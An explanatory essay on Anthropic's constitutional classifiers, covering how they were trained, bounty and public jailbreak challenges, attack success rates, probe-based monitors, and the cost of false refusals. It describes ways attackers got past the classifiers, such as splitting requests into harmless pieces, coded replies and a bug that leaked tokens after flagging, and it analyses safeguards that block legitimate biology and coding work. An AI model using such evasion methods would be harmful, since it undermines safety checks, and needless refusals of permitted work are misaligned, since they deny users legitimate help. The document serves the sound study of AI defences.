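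Their method starts with a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. They call it a constitution, although it is separate from the document of that name that describes how Claude should behave. Explaining school chemistry is on the permitted list, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is on the forbidden one. The researchers turned the list into training data as follows:

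1. A language model without safety training wrote questions on every topic, and then both harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs altered these texts by translating them, rewording them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Each version kept the label of the original.
3. A model that had descriptions of known attack methods wrote new attacks, some of them spread over several turns.
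4. The researchers added harmless material from contractors and trained the classifiers on the whole collection.

This method applies adversarial training to the classifiers instead of the chatbot. In early experiments, the researchers trained the chatbot itself on successful attacks, but the protection did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to code. Separate classifiers are also easier to update, because developers can revise the list and repeat the process without retraining Claude.

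One classifier reads the user's input. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with Claude, since the other classifier reads only the reply and might not understand a coded one. This output classifier produces a new score after every token, so users can read the reply while Claude is still generating it. The score after token $t$ is

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $z_\tau$ is the classifier's raw score after token $\tau$ and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The software stops the reply as soon as $p_t$ exceeds a threshold. In training, the classifier had to predict from each partial reply whether the complete reply would be harmful. Learning only from the highest score can be unstable, so training began with each token's own score and gradually shifted to the maximum.

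A reply can still reveal something before its score gets high enough. In a check on 10,000 attacks, this happened in 1.17% of them.

### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

The researchers first built a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Through HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, they invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part and together spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

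The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safety training. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten, but nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, though the most successful tester reached six by combining several reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

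The researchers then replayed a sample of the testers' prompts to measure how much each safeguard reduced harmful answers. With safety training alone, Claude gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding an input classifier lowered this to 2%, and using both input and output classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%, probably because many testers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous.

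Some of the best reports earned their points this way, or by getting very long answers that happened to mention the right terms, so the scores may overstate what the testers achieved. On the other hand, testers got paid for half the detail and had little reason to look for more. One report did seem to answer everything, but this was because of a mistake in the ordinary code around the classifier, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. The fault in Instagram's password resets was also in ordinary code.

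The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website because the researchers had set its thresholds for maximum security. Its classifiers were expensive to run because they were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public announcement of the work, gives no figure for the computing cost but acknowledges that such a system might not be practical to deploy.

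#### What the researchers changed

For the revised system, Anthropic greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds, added more kinds of altered text and switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. With these changes, a system with the prototype's rules refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. A narrower version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. This version increased the computation needed for a reply by 23.7%.

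The fairest comparison with the prototype's 44% is 1.74%, because the 0.38-point figure comes from a system with less to block. Both figures are averages over all subjects, but Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions.

The researchers tested the chemical-weapons version of the classifiers without human attackers, using 10,000 machine-made attacks that included methods they had kept out of the training. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The 86% is high partly because the researchers had discarded attacks that failed even on a model without safety training. They also used their own collection of attacks to help choose the thresholds, so the 4.4% may be slightly too low.

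### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then gave the public a week to try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. After five days, nobody had got the model to answer all eight questions, but four participants did so in the last two days.

One of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some of the other questions. The other two got all the answers but had no method general enough to count as universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total. It announced the first prizes only on the third day, so the system may have held for five days partly because serious attackers started late.

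The success rate of about 1.2% of participants is a poor measure of the system's security, because once one person has a universal jailbreak, others can copy it. The time spent is more informative. Participants together spent about 925 hours for each one who succeeded.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. A program told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and retrain the classifiers against a new attack. The average participant held nearly 900 chats, which Anthropic would probably have noticed if it had been checking accounts. The published results don't include the share of harmless messages that this version refused or how much computing it used.

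#### Do partial successes matter?

Willison was disappointed that the paid test had aimed only for a single universal jailbreak. In his view, an attack that answered some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The reply in Sharma and colleagues' paper is a simple model of a project with many steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. The best tester got full detail on six of ten questions, so they give an attacker a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a partial one:

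$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over 50 steps, the chance of success is $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, without classifiers and $0.77^{50}$, or about 0.0002%, with them. By this calculation, the classifiers make success about 36,000 times less likely, but the paper's figure is roughly 100,000 times.

The model's result depends heavily on the number of steps. For a project with three steps, the classifiers would lower the chance of success only from 86% to 46%. The model also assumes that an attacker never corrects a mistake by asking a follow-up question, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. Willison's objection is therefore strongest where a single answer is enough to cause harm.

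### A cheaper guard that reads both sides

Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking the input and the reply separately. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have Claude disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. These methods also make the model less capable. In a test on difficult science questions, one method cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

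In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the input that led to it. This took more compute, so they next added a less demanding classifier in front. It screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total. A false alarm at this stage leads to a closer look instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can flag exchanges fairly readily without bothering honest users.

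In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. While Claude processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe is a simple formula that turns these into a score:

$$z_{\text{probe}} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are weights that the probe learned in training. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the probe would need about 380,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In training, the probe's scores were averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not block a harmless reply.

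If the probe's score is high enough, the software runs a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works better than either part because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

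| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

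*The last column sets the cost of the oldest system at 100.*

The clearest result is the lower cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The gain in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious attack, after 30 hours. At the oldest system's rate, the testers' 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 such attacks. Even at that rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between tests. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but outside experts found some for the third system with automated tools and considerable effort.

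Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the small sample of 2025, and the 0.05% from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for their version of the older design, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. The 0.05% covers everything the system flagged, so the rate for honest messages may be slightly lower.

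### How Anthropic guards its current models

Anthropic accepted more false alarms when it released a more capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 were deliberately cautious at its launch in June and took effect, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in the earlier test, which is a share of messages, not sessions. At that rate, about 1% of 20-message sessions would include a refusal, if each message's chance of refusal were independent.

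A user whose message triggers the classifiers now usually gets an answer from an older, less capable Claude model instead of a refusal. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, is gentler on honest users, but it can confuse them. In July, some users were convinced that Fable 5 had got worse. The software blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that outside testers found that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

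That was just after Fable 5 returned. US export controls, prompted by a jailbreak, had forced its withdrawal. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked this jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, but the figure covers only that one known method.

Biology users had the most reason to complain. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost every biology question because Fable 5 could give someone making a weapon help that was unavailable elsewhere. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests that triggered the classifiers and sessions that stopped mid-task.

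In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, described the harmless uses in much more detail and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, which mainly helps people who want to understand a symptom, a test result or a lesson. It also reports that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no detection rate, so readers can't tell whether the classifier now misses more of them. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin by knowingly blocking requests that are very likely harmless.

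Cybersecurity safeguards also measurably lower performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them isolates the safeguards' effect. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity classifiers that reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. He adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. A fallback therefore limits what an attacker can get, but an attack can still succeed.

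Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest models. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in these fields can apply to use Mythos.

### Fifty-three honest messages for every attack

As with checks on accounts, most of what a classifier blocks can be honest, because attacks are rare. Let $m$ be the share of messages that are malicious, $d$ the share of those that the classifier detects and $f$ the share of honest messages that it blocks. The number of honest messages blocked for each attack caught is

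$$\frac{(1-m)\,f}{m\,d}$$

Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is malicious, and that the classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest messages. Among 10,000 messages, it blocks about 50 honest ones and catches an average of 0.95 attacks, so about 53 honest messages are blocked for each attack caught. The table shows results for other assumptions, with detection kept at 95%.

| Malicious messages | False refusal rate | Honest messages blocked per attack caught |
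|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 44% | 4,631 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 526 |

Catching more attacks would hardly change the ratio of blocked honest messages to blocked attacks. Even if the classifier in the example caught every attack, it would block 50 honest messages for each attack. Cutting false refusals by 90% would lower that number to 5, so Anthropic's work on harmless topics matters as much as its work on attacks.

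At 53 to 1, blocking prevents more harm than it causes, on average, if a successful attack does more than 53 times as much harm as a blocked honest message. A biological weapon would easily do that much harm. An undeserved $10 discount at a shop probably wouldn't, if a blocked customer might take their business elsewhere.

#### Who bears the false refusals

False refusals also fall unevenly across users, which the average rate doesn't show. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 honest messages are about chemistry, and half of the 50 false refusals fall on them. The overall rate is 0.5%, and most users would never notice the classifier, but a chemist would see a quarter of their chemistry messages blocked.

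Fable poses a similar problem for professional researchers. Its classifiers still send requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic admits that this makes Fable unusable for professional biology and drug development. It defends the policy by arguing that dangerous and beneficial work often look the same. Making a live vaccine, for instance, involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and skilled attackers know how to present their work as ordinary research.

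Anthropic has responded to the researchers by offering verified access, which bases the decision partly on who sent a message instead of only on its wording. This resembles the remedy for Instagram's account recovery. It should help people at established laboratories, but independent researchers and students may find it harder to qualify, and anyone who steals a verified account also gets its privileges.

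### How much effort attackers now need

Outside tests provide some check on Anthropic's own results. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with its American counterpart, CAISI, to attack several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the two institutes found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic changed the system's design in response.

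The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, although the institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

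More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Six hours is not long for a determined criminal, but the team's members attack models for a living and have custom software for it. An ordinary user would probably need far longer, which would give the operator more time to notice the attempts.

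### Harms outside the rules

Strong protection often covers only a few subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's attack team describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributes improvements in safeguards to developers' effort and investment rather than to more capable models, so there is little reason to expect protection to improve for the remaining subjects without more work from developers.

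Defenders of the method can reply that its rules are easy to extend. Anthropic started with weapons and now has classifiers for cybersecurity too. But each new subject adds its own false refusals. If ten classifiers each blocked a different 0.05% of honest messages, together they would block 0.5%, the rate in the example with 53 blocked messages per attack.

Adding topics to a classifier's forbidden list would not prevent every harm. With "refund fraud" on the list, for example, the classifier could not identify which customers are lying, so a service desk still needs to check its own records.

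A defence's success against a fixed set of attacks overstates how well it will hold up against attackers who adapt. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers may not stop every universal jailbreak and recommends using other defences alongside them. Limiting retries would be an obvious choice, since both the institute's team and the participants in the public challenge needed a great many attempts.
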